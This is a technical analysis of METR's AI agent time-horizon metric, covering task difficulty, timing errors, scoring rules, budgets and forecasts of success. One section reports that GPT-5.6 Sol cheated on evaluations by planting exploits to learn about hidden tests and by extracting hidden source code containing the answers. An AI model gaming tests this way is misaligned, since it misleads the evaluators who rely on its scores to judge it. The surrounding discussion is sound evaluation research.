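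The real split is probably a little less sharp, because a few attempts aren't enough to distinguish a task the agent always passes from one it usually passes. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would pass six times in a row about half the time. METR says a two-hour horizon means something between passing half of all two-hour tasks and having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5's results are closer to the first. On most tasks near its horizon, the residual (observed success minus the success that human time predicts) is therefore close to plus or minus 50 percentage points.

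### How much difficulty varies at the same length

METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 data, drops that assumption. It uses item response theory, but ties each task's difficulty d to its human time t:

$$d = a + b\log t + u$$

The term u is the task's own departure from the average difficulty for its length. A task with a positive u is as hard as an average task that takes people longer, namely

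$$t^{*} = t\,\exp(u/b)$$

If a 10-minute task is as hard for AI models as an average 50-minute task, t* is 50 minutes.

In the reanalysis, one standard deviation of u multiplies the equivalent time by an estimated factor of about 4.7, and two standard deviations by about 23. About two thirds of one-hour tasks would then be as hard as average tasks that take 13 minutes to 4.7 hours. One in 20 would be as hard as average tasks that take under 3 minutes or over 23 hours.

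This is close to the typical error implied by Liu and colleagues' fit, which is about a factor of four. Both analyses use METR's tasks, so the agreement doesn't show that the spread is the same elsewhere. The analyses also reveal little about tasks that no model solves, since those failures show only that the tasks are too hard for the best model. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis because the difficulty estimates would be unreliable.

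### An average task or a random one?

When difficulty varies this much, an "80% horizon" can mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The second is shorter because the unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it.

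Suppose an agent passes every task with an equivalent time of up to one hour and fails everything harder. It always passes average tasks that take people just under an hour, so its 80% horizon for average tasks is one hour. If the spread is 4.7, its 80% horizon for randomly drawn tasks is only about 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon is one hour under both definitions.

This agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, yet its success rate across tasks declines gradually as human time increases, with a slope of roughly 0.8 per doubling. METR's measured slope is about 0.6. Differences in difficulty between tasks could therefore produce most of the gradual decline in METR's curves and most of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

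The reanalysis finds a much larger difference between the two definitions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR's original figure was 15 minutes. The reanalysis's author argues that METR's 80% horizons describe average tasks and so overstate what models can do about tenfold.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, replied that METR's curve is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits the curve to attempts at all the tasks, so their spread in difficulty already flattens it. The reanalysis's author accepted that it had described METR's method incorrectly.

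Barry agrees that the random-task definition is right, but his model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the strongest recent AI models. His results therefore differ from the reanalysis's by more than a factor of ten, although both models were built to answer the same question. He suspects that one reason is how they treat tasks whose human time was estimated rather than measured. The reanalysis counts errors in the estimates as variation in difficulty, while his model handles estimated and measured tasks separately and calculates horizons only from the measured ones.

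If every task had the same slope, the spread of 4.7 would separate the two 80% horizons by a factor of about 3.7 at most, not the 26 found in the reanalysis. The reanalysis also gives each task its own slope, which may account for the rest, since a task on which ability hardly matters lowers the average success of even a strong model. The figure of 0.8 minutes falls in the gap between METR's SWAA tasks and most of its HCAST tasks, and it depends much more on the statistical model's assumptions than on results for tasks of that length. Timing people on a few dozen agent tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and counting an AI model's successes on them would be a better test than another statistical model.

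### Wrong times and faulty tasks

Some of the spread comes from errors in the human times. If a task that takes people one hour is recorded as taking four, every model will seem unexpectedly good at it.

METR's estimates of the timing errors give a rough idea of how much of the spread they could explain. On a natural-logarithm scale, a spread of 4.7 is a variance of about 2.4. METR puts the error variance at about 0.2 for a time averaged over three baselines and 1.1 for a researcher's estimate. Subtracting the error would leave a spread of about 4.4 if every task had three baselines, and about 3.1 if every time were an estimate. The real suite has both kinds of task, so the true spread is probably between these figures. Even at 3.1, two tasks that take people equally long often differ several-fold in difficulty for a model. The calculation assumes that METR's error for estimated times also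 holds for tasks nobody has completed, where it could be larger.

Other mismatches come from faults in the tasks. When METR (2026) updated its original suite, it removed or revised 40% of the tasks, usually because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tests that an agent could pass without doing the work. It gave 26 of the revised tasks a new human time, and many of the other revisions may have been minor.

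Faults in a task or its scoring can make AI success rates lower or higher than human time predicts. A scoring error counts correct solutions as failures, and a test that an agent can exploit makes a long task look easy. Impossible tasks are a less likely explanation for unexpected failures, because METR had people complete every task in the original suite at least once.

### Do models find the same tasks hard?

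If the same tasks were harder or easier for every model than their human times predict, researchers could correct each task's time once and use the corrected figure for all models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates across tasks. Much of this correlation comes from task length, since nearly all models pass the tasks that take people seconds and fail most of those that take many hours.

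Comparing each model's results with its own curve removes the effect of length and lowers the correlation to 0.38. The measure is

$$\text{excess} = \frac{S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}}}{S_{\text{predicted}}}$$

If a model's excess is the sum of a part common to all models and a part of its own, the correlation equals the common share, so nearly 40% would be common and the rest specific to each model.

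That division is only approximate, because the formula gives unexpected successes far more weight than unexpected failures. A model has an excess of 9 if it always passes a task with a predicted success rate of 10%, but an excess of −1 if it always fails a task with a predicted rate of 90%. A few unexpected successes on long tasks can therefore dominate the correlation.

Errors in human times also make the models look more alike, since they shift every model's residual on a task in the same direction. Some of the shared 40% may therefore come from timing error rather than a weakness the models have in common. Recalculating the correlation for tasks with three or more baselines would show how much of it does.

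*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives a higher estimate of how much difficulty agents share. It fits one difficulty number per task and one ability number per agent, without using human times. In 93.7% of comparisons between a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, the fitted model gives the success a higher predicted chance of succeeding. This figure comes from the same results used for fitting, and many of the comparisons are easy, such as a strong agent on a simple task against a weak agent on a hard one. The paper also notes that its difficulty numbers may include the effects of scoring strictness, task familiarity, feasibility, and noise. The high score therefore shows that agents tend to fail the same tasks, but not that the work itself causes those failures.

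The possible causes of a residual should leave different traces:

| Cause | Effect across models | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong human time | Same direction for all | Time more people |
| Faulty scoring | Similar for most | Have an expert judge the rejected solutions |
| Obstacle that agents share | Most fail, often at the same point | Read the failed attempts |
| Skill or weakness of one model | Differs between models | Compare models with similar horizons |

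### Messy tasks

METR staff had noticed that agents did worse on tasks that resembled untidy real work, so Kwa and colleagues tested whether this untidiness explained the residuals. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

A task gets a point if it involves a resource that can run out, such as a limited number of queries to a program that checks answers. It also gets points for an environment that changes while the agent works, an opponent that exploits weak play, and having no way to check an answer before submitting it. Another point applies if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.

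The tasks' messiness scores averaged 3.2 and none was above 8, so the suite covers only the less messy half of the scale. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On HCAST tasks, each additional point on the score lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. If two tasks each take people an hour, the one with a score of 6 would have a success rate about 40 percentage points lower than the one with a score of 1. The score explained a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained (R² = 0.25), so knowing it would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 13%.

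Longer tasks also tend to be messier, and the suite has very few short, messy ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The curve for human time already includes some of the effect of messiness, so the 8 points may understate that effect and the slope for human time may overstate the effect of length. Fitting both variables together would separate the effects better, and adding short, messy tasks and long, tidy ones would help more.

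Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in the opposite direction. They chose features they thought made tasks harder for the models they had seen, so the score was partly selected to match those models' failures. They expect it to work less well for models released long before or after the study. In their data, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks, so the gap between them didn't close. The 8-point figure may not hold for the agents of 2026.

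A small experiment shows that untidiness can affect people and agents differently. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of research papers, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the question less specific about where to look. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The curve relating o1's success rate to human completion time would have predicted a fall from about 60% to 43%.

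The original question mentioned "the AR report". o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more broadly and found the right report more often. METR made only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so chance may account for some of the improvement. The searches are better evidence that the phrase misled o1, even though it helped people.

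### Costly feedback and missing information

Two of the hardest tasks for their length in the 2025 study were "blackbox" and "symbolic regression". In each, the agent must work out a hidden function that is hard to probe. Kwa and colleagues found that without an easy check, such as a set of tests to run, all the models often failed to determine whether their solution was right.

Human time poorly reflects the difficulty added by a limit on queries. A person who plans each query carefully might finish a task with such a limit in an hour, but an agent that uses up its queries on poor guesses will fail, even if it has plenty of time left.

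The models also tended not to look for information they needed. In one task, the instructions pointed to a local document that described a programming interface. Agents usually started by guessing the interface's commands and read the document only after an error, even in runs that eventually succeeded. In another task, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding and tried one encoding after another. METR never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies a file's type. Guessing like this usually wastes only a little effort, but it can make an agent fail the task if each guess uses up a limited resource.

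Obstacles of this kind can be temporary. On one version of the symbolic regression task, Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of attempts. The task is public, so the newer model may have seen it in training, although Anthropic says it didn't train on it. If the gain is real, a large residual in 2025 was a poor predictor of performance on the same task a year later.

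### How agents fail

Kwa and colleagues also read a random sample of failed attempts by two older models, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, and gave each attempt one main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
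| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often got stuck in a loop, while o1 seldom did. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it or without reading all the relevant files. o1 passed more tasks than GPT-4, so its failures came from harder ones, and the two columns don't compare the models on equally hard tasks. Both models are also long out of date.

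*OSWorld 2.0* reports somewhat different failures in more recent agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These agents rarely fail because of basic clicking or coding. They forget constraints in the instructions, miss information that arrives while they work, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final checks. They use less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own mistakes. Agents in 2026 could do much more of the work than earlier ones, but they still often failed to check it.

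The scores fit this description. In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 earns 54.8% of the available partial credit but completes only 20.6% of the tasks. In the expense-claim task, for instance, an agent has to find an employee detail in an old report, react to a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. An agent that misses the email can fill in most of the form correctly and still fail the task.

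The failures are most common when the agent has to recover or keep track of information that isn't on the screen. This includes inferring unstated facts, following many items at once, resolving conflicting records, and noticing changes. Tasks that take people longer don't necessarily require more of this. For example, a person may deal with a new email in a minute, so it adds little to the task's length, but the agent's success can depend on it.

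Several of these obstacles resemble METR's messiness features, which is some evidence that the 2025 study's findings aren't specific to the models it tested. But *OSWorld 2.0* builds its tasks around ten such challenges because earlier benchmarks had few of them, so the frequency of these failures partly reflects the choice of tasks. METR's suite could not have revealed all of these failures. METR wrote in January 2026 that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth exchange with a person, so an agent can't fail one by neglecting to ask a question.

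Agents sometimes fail because of a task's interface. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who write tests for agents, notes that an interactive text interface, which people find straightforward, can stop an agent completely. People finish such a task quickly but agents rarely succeed at it, even though the underlying problem may be easy for the model.

### Tasks that are easier than their human time suggests

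Models should do better than human time predicts when people spend most of that time on something the model can skip. Recall is the obvious candidate, since it took up over a quarter of the baseliners' time.

An average amount of recall makes little difference, however. If recall took up a quarter of a one-hour task and a model could skip it, the task would be as hard for the model as a 45-minute one. With a slope of 0.6, that multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.3. For skipping recall to make a task as easy as one 4.7 times shorter (one standard deviation in the reanalysis), recall would have to take up nearly 80% of the person's time. That is plausible for a professional working with an unfamiliar tool, but not for most tasks in the suite.

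On short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit, so this overhead may matter more there than on long tasks. Two tasks with the same human time of 10 minutes could therefore contain 7.5 minutes and 2.5 minutes of actual work. This may be one reason why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for models hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

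Optimisation problems are the clearest measured example. The standard curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts about 56% success on 8-hour tasks, but the model achieved 86% to 100% on four RE-Bench tasks. In these tasks the agent can run an experiment, see whether the result has improved, and try again. Feedback is easy to get, unlike in the hidden-function tasks, and an agent can make many more attempts than a person in the same time.

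The 8-hour rating may also make the result seem more surprising than it is, since 8 hours is the time METR gave its baseliners. If they reached most of their final score in the first few hours, the pass mark represents less than 8 hours of work. Plotting the baseliners' scores against time would show whether they did.

Not every model does well on these tasks. In the 2025 study, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar success rates on HCAST, at 65% and 58%, but o3 succeeded on 40% of attempts at RE-Bench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4%. With a slope of 0.6, their horizons predict about 22% and 14%. The predictions were too low for o3 and too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so no single correction to the 8-hour rating would have fixed both.

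Models may also do better on long, repetitive work than human completion time predicts, but benchmarks contain little of it. METR excludes work that people could easily split into separate pieces. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* advises against making a task harder by adding more of the same, on the grounds that real difficulty is conceptual. Both rules make sense for a demanding test, but they exclude many of the long tasks on which a model might do unexpectedly well.

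## How much depends on what counts as success?

METR's curve shows how often a model meets a particular scoring rule on tasks of a given length. Scoring the same attempts by a different rule can make the horizon several times longer or shorter.

### Graded scores

Some of METR's tasks give a score between 0 and 1, so METR has to set a pass mark. On HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. Human attempts also had to reach that target to count as successful. If it were lower, agents would pass more often, but people would also reach it sooner, so the task would count as shorter. On RE-Bench, the human time is fixed, so a lower pass mark would change only the agents' success rate. The RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

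A pass mark discards information about near misses. If the mark is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.55 on every attempt gets the same 0% success rate as one that does nothing. When Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from the continuous scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from about one hour to nearly two.

They think continuous scoring makes better use of the RE-Bench results but overstates the horizons of recent models. On most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than matching a person half the time. Longer tasks are also more likely to have graded scores, so partial credit probably raises measured success more on long tasks than on short ones, which would make success look less dependent on human time.

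### Tests and human reviewers

Code can pass its tests and still need work before anyone would use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not see the maintainers' tests, passed them on 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts about 44% for a 1.3-hour task.

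METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 passed the maintainers' tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a functional error that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

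No successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%. If the slope stayed at 0.6, an 18% success rate on 1.3-hour tasks would imply a horizon of about 14 minutes, so even a generous reading of the review results makes the model's horizon about four times shorter. But the sample is small, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR (2026) made a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 tasks and came from five models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the code. In the main analysis, a solution had to pass both the benchmark's tests and the review, so review could only lower the success rate. Requiring solutions to pass the tests probably excluded few good ones. In a side check of solutions that had failed the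 tests, the maintainers found an acceptable solution for only one of 27 issues.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the test pass rates.

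The horizons differed even more:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The scoring rule also changes how the models rank. GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon when tests determine success, but ties for the shortest when maintainers do. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

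METR is confident that horizons based on the maintainers' decisions are much shorter, but the individual figures are unstable. The benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of human times, so a two-minute horizon is an extrapolation. If METR fitted the horizons to the maintainers' raw decisions, part of the difference also comes from the inconsistency that led maintainers to reject a third of the human solutions.

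### Does the gap widen on longer tasks?

A stricter rule can shorten the horizon without changing the slope. Suppose that satisfying a reviewer makes every task as hard as satisfying the tests on a task k times as long. The curve for review is then

$$p_{\text{review}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log kt)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log (h/k) - \log t)\big)$$

The horizon drops from h to h/k and the slope β stays the same. METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to a k of roughly 7.

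If reviewers instead accept a fixed share of the solutions that pass the tests, the slope falls. For an agent with a one-hour horizon by tests and a slope of 0.6, the two possibilities look like this:

| Human time | Passes tests | Accepted, if reviewers take half of those | Accepted, if k is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 38% | 38% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 12% | 5% |
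| Slope per doubling | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.6 |

If reviewers accept a fixed half of test-passing solutions, success cannot exceed 50%. This lowers success most on short tasks, which flattens the curve. For the slope to stay at 0.6, reviewers would have to accept half of the test-passing solutions to 15-minute tasks but less than a quarter of those to four-hour tasks. Success would depend more on human time under review than under tests only if acceptance fell even faster than that.

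METR's two studies suggest that test-passing AI solutions are less likely to be acceptable on larger tasks. In the 2026 study, the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, and maintainers would have merged roughly half of the test-passing AI solutions, after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. In the 2025 study, the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, and none of the four test-passing AI solutions was acceptable.

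But four solutions is a very small sample. Even if reviewers accepted half of all solutions, they would reject all four 1 time in 16. The 2025 review also required adequate tests, while the 2026 maintainers were told to ignore whether tests were adequate. The four would have failed without that requirement too, since every solution in the 2025 review had at least three kinds of fault. The studies also used different projects, reviewers and sets of models, so task length may not explain the difference.

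The kinds of fault suggest that both patterns occur. A project's formatting and documentation rules apply to pull requests of every size, so an agent that ignores them will fail at any task length, much as it would at a single fixed obstacle. Hidden bugs and damage to other parts of the code should become more likely as a change gets larger. In the 2025 study, formatting and documentation faults were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed, so they seem to have little to do with how hard the agent found the core problem.

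METR may already have the data for a better test of whether the gap between passing tests and maintainer approval widens as tasks get longer. The maintainers in the 2026 study estimated how long each task would take them from scratch. METR could plot the share of test-passing solutions that maintainers accepted against those estimates, instead of relying on the benchmark's broad time bands.

Such a test would also need consistent reviewers, because random mistakes in pass-or-fail judgements flatten the curve relating success to human time. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to METR's internal coding issues, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, but contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. Using outside reviewers could therefore make human time look like a weaker predictor than it is.

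### Attempts that cheat

An agent can also get a passing score without doing the work. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the agent raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. METR flags suspicious attempts using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review them before finalising the scores. It normally counts cheating as failure.

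The estimated time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how attempts that exploit the evaluation are counted. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

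According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6's time horizon would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would be nearly seven working weeks.

None of these methods shows how often the model would have succeeded honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting them all as successes measures a different skill. Finding a leaked answer may be no harder on a 20-hour task than on a one-hour task, so the success rate would hardly fall as human time rises. The nearly flat curve could then cross 50% at a task length far beyond the longest task in the suite.

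Discarding cheating attempts can change both a task's measured success rate and which tasks the curve is fitted to. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It succeeds twice and fails once without cheating, and it cheats on the other three attempts. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards the cheating attempts and 83% if cheating counts as success. If the agent cheats on all six attempts, discarding them removes the task altogether. This happened to several long tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a strong model's horizon depends heavily on long tasks. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding also removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, so the measured success rate is too high.

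METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. They depend on how METR detects cheating and how it scores the cheating it detects. The detected rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from the long-run trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. That conclusion doesn't rely on the fitted curve. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give a more useful horizon than any of the three treatments.

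### Tools and budgets

The software around a model also affects whether an attempt succeeds. METR mostly uses two set-ups, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent takes one action at a time. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals to choose one.

METR (2026) tested the suspicion that commercial coding tools would give longer horizons, using Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a moderate difference could still exist.

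METR also corrected some scores by hand, because the scoring program had rejected correct answers with extra spaces or line breaks. Other failures came from how the agents worked. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes used up most of a limited number of queries in an automated script that didn't print the results. With Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, though there was no user. People usually supervise these tools, so the results don't show how well the tools perform in normal use.

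The choice of set-up may matter more outside METR's suite, as GPT-5's results on Project Euler suggest. Even on that suite, preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using one set-up for every model could favour some of them.

Every agent also has a limit on how many tokens it can use. METR limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens, but the model's success with Claude Code was still rising near that limit. When METR raised the limit to 32 million, its preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed. But in Lyptus Research's cybersecurity study, a higher limit more than tripled the horizon.

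Kwa and colleagues found that most models' success rates levelled off at budgets far below the maximum, so the exact limit mattered little. METR (2026) points out that reporting success at a plateau makes sense only if there is one. If success keeps rising with the budget, a model has a different horizon at each budget. An alternative is to fix a target score and report the budget needed to reach it, but this gives no finite answer if the model can't reach the target.

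A budget could also grow with human time, so that agents are less likely to run out of tokens on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a software engineer $143.61 an hour for the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost.

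If spending on each attempt were capped at one tenth of what a human would be paid for the task, the cap would be about $14 for a one-hour task and $115 for an eight-hour one. Most of the successful attempts in the 2025 study would have stayed within this cap. Comparing success rates under this cap with those under a fixed token limit would show how much of the decline in success on longer tasks comes from the budget.

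## Can human time tell a user whether a model will fail at a particular task?

A user wants to know whether an agent running GPT-5 will complete a programming task that would take a skilled newcomer to the project about two hours. METR originally estimated that agent's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve gives the agent a 53% chance of completing the task.

### Widening the forecast

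The 53% forecast is calculated as if the user knew the horizon and the task's length exactly. METR later remeasured the horizon at 214 minutes on its larger suite, which would raise the forecast to 62%. A METR author puts the usual error in METR's horizons at about a factor of two in either direction. That error alone could put the forecast from the original horizon anywhere between 38% and 67%.

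The user's estimate of the task's length adds more uncertainty. METR's researchers came within a factor of 4 of the true time in about 80% of cases. If a user estimates equally well, a task they put at 2 hours will probably take between 30 minutes and 8 hours. The curve gives a 79% chance of success at 30 minutes and 25% at 8 hours. Including the horizon's error barely widens this range, to between 24% and 80%. The central forecast stays near 53% because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out this close to the horizon.

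The forecast also depends on whose time is used. On METR's own code, contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers. If a user who knows the project well would need two hours, a newcomer might need 80 minutes more, and using the newcomer's time lowers the forecast to 42%.

A change of domain has the largest effect:

| What the user assumes | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| A two-hour task and the original horizon | 53% |
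| The remeasured horizon | 62% |
| A horizon half or twice the original | 38% to 67% |
| A time estimate wrong by up to a factor of 4 | 25% to 79% |
| Two hours for an insider, 80 minutes more for a newcomer | 42% |
| Visual computer use, with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter | 2% to 4% |

METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, according to METR's note on the limits of its method. A user who can't tell whether a new kind of task is more like programming (about 53%) or visual computer use (about 3%) could average the two forecasts and get about 28%. That average reflects the user's doubt about which forecast applies. If the task resembles one of the two, the model's real chance of success is near the forecast for that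 kind of task.

Some tasks are worth handing to an agent only if success is almost certain. The same note mentions a threshold of 98% or more for work where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. On this agent's curve, only tasks that take people less than about a minute and a half would meet that threshold.

### Right on average, uninformative on the task

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 53% chance happen 53% of the time. The forecast for GPT-5 could be perfectly calibrated on two-hour tasks and still be of little use for predicting whether it will fail a particular one, because on most tasks of about that length the agent either always passes or always fails.

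The AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well a forecast separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Even if an agent's success followed METR's curve exactly, the AUC would depend on how much the tasks differ in length. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and task lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would be:

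| Shortest to longest task | Doublings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 85 minutes | 1 | 0.55 |
| 15 minutes to 4 hours | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 minutes to 32 hours | 10 | 0.86 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every row. A developer whose tasks all take about an hour would get almost no help from human time, although the same curve would look impressive on a benchmark whose tasks range from minutes to days.

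A model's average accuracy can give well-calibrated forecasts without showing which questions the model will fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put together a large collection of questions for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of them correctly. Forecasting an 84% chance of success on every similar question would be well calibrated, but the AUC would be 0.5, which is chance level.

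### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues tried to do better by describing each question in more detail. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. They had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and called the rated collection ADeLe. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with ratings that five people had settled on together.

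A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, when no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A set of these abilities can suggest why a model will fail, which a horizon can't do. If a question needs level 4 reasoning and the model's reasoning ability is 2, the model will probably fail even if its scientific knowledge is strong.

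For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict which questions it would get right. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text directly. The AUCs below are averages across the language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Predictor | New questions | New kinds of task | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
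| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Human time, unusualness and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All ratings except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The text-based predictors lose more accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, probably because they learn features of the wording that don't carry over. The ratings lose some accuracy too, especially for reasoning models. For o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

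Volume, one of the 18 scales, is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs, as estimated by GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it alone. The closest result is the row that combines it with unusualness and guessability, and time alone would probably do worse on new questions than the three together. Leaving out all three lowers the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the other ratings contain most of the useful information.

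This may understate how well human time predicts whether agents succeed. The collection consists of text questions that a model answers in one response, and few of them are likely to take a person hours. If the questions cover a narrower range of times than METR's suite, it is harder to separate successes from failures by time. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the collection has few questions hard enough to challenge the best of them.

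### Predicting coding agents' failures

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) made a similar attempt for agents in *Agent Psychometrics*, using four coding benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from agents' results. They then trained a model to predict that difficulty from the task's description, code, tests and reference solution, so that it could also estimate the difficulty of tasks no agent had attempted.

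In one version, a language model rated each task on points such as how much specialised knowledge it needs and how easily someone could check the result. These ratings gave the following AUCs on unseen tasks:

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Ratings from the description alone | Ratings from all materials | Difficulty estimated from agents' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
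| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The last column is an upper limit because it uses the results it is supposed to predict. The gap between that column and the ratings shows how much of a task's difficulty the ratings miss.

The "description alone" column is usually closer to a user's situation, since someone who already had a reference solution wouldn't need the agent. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run nearly as fast as an expert's version, the description predicted success no better than the agent's average success rate did. The reference solution helped most there, perhaps because it shows which optimisation the expert found.

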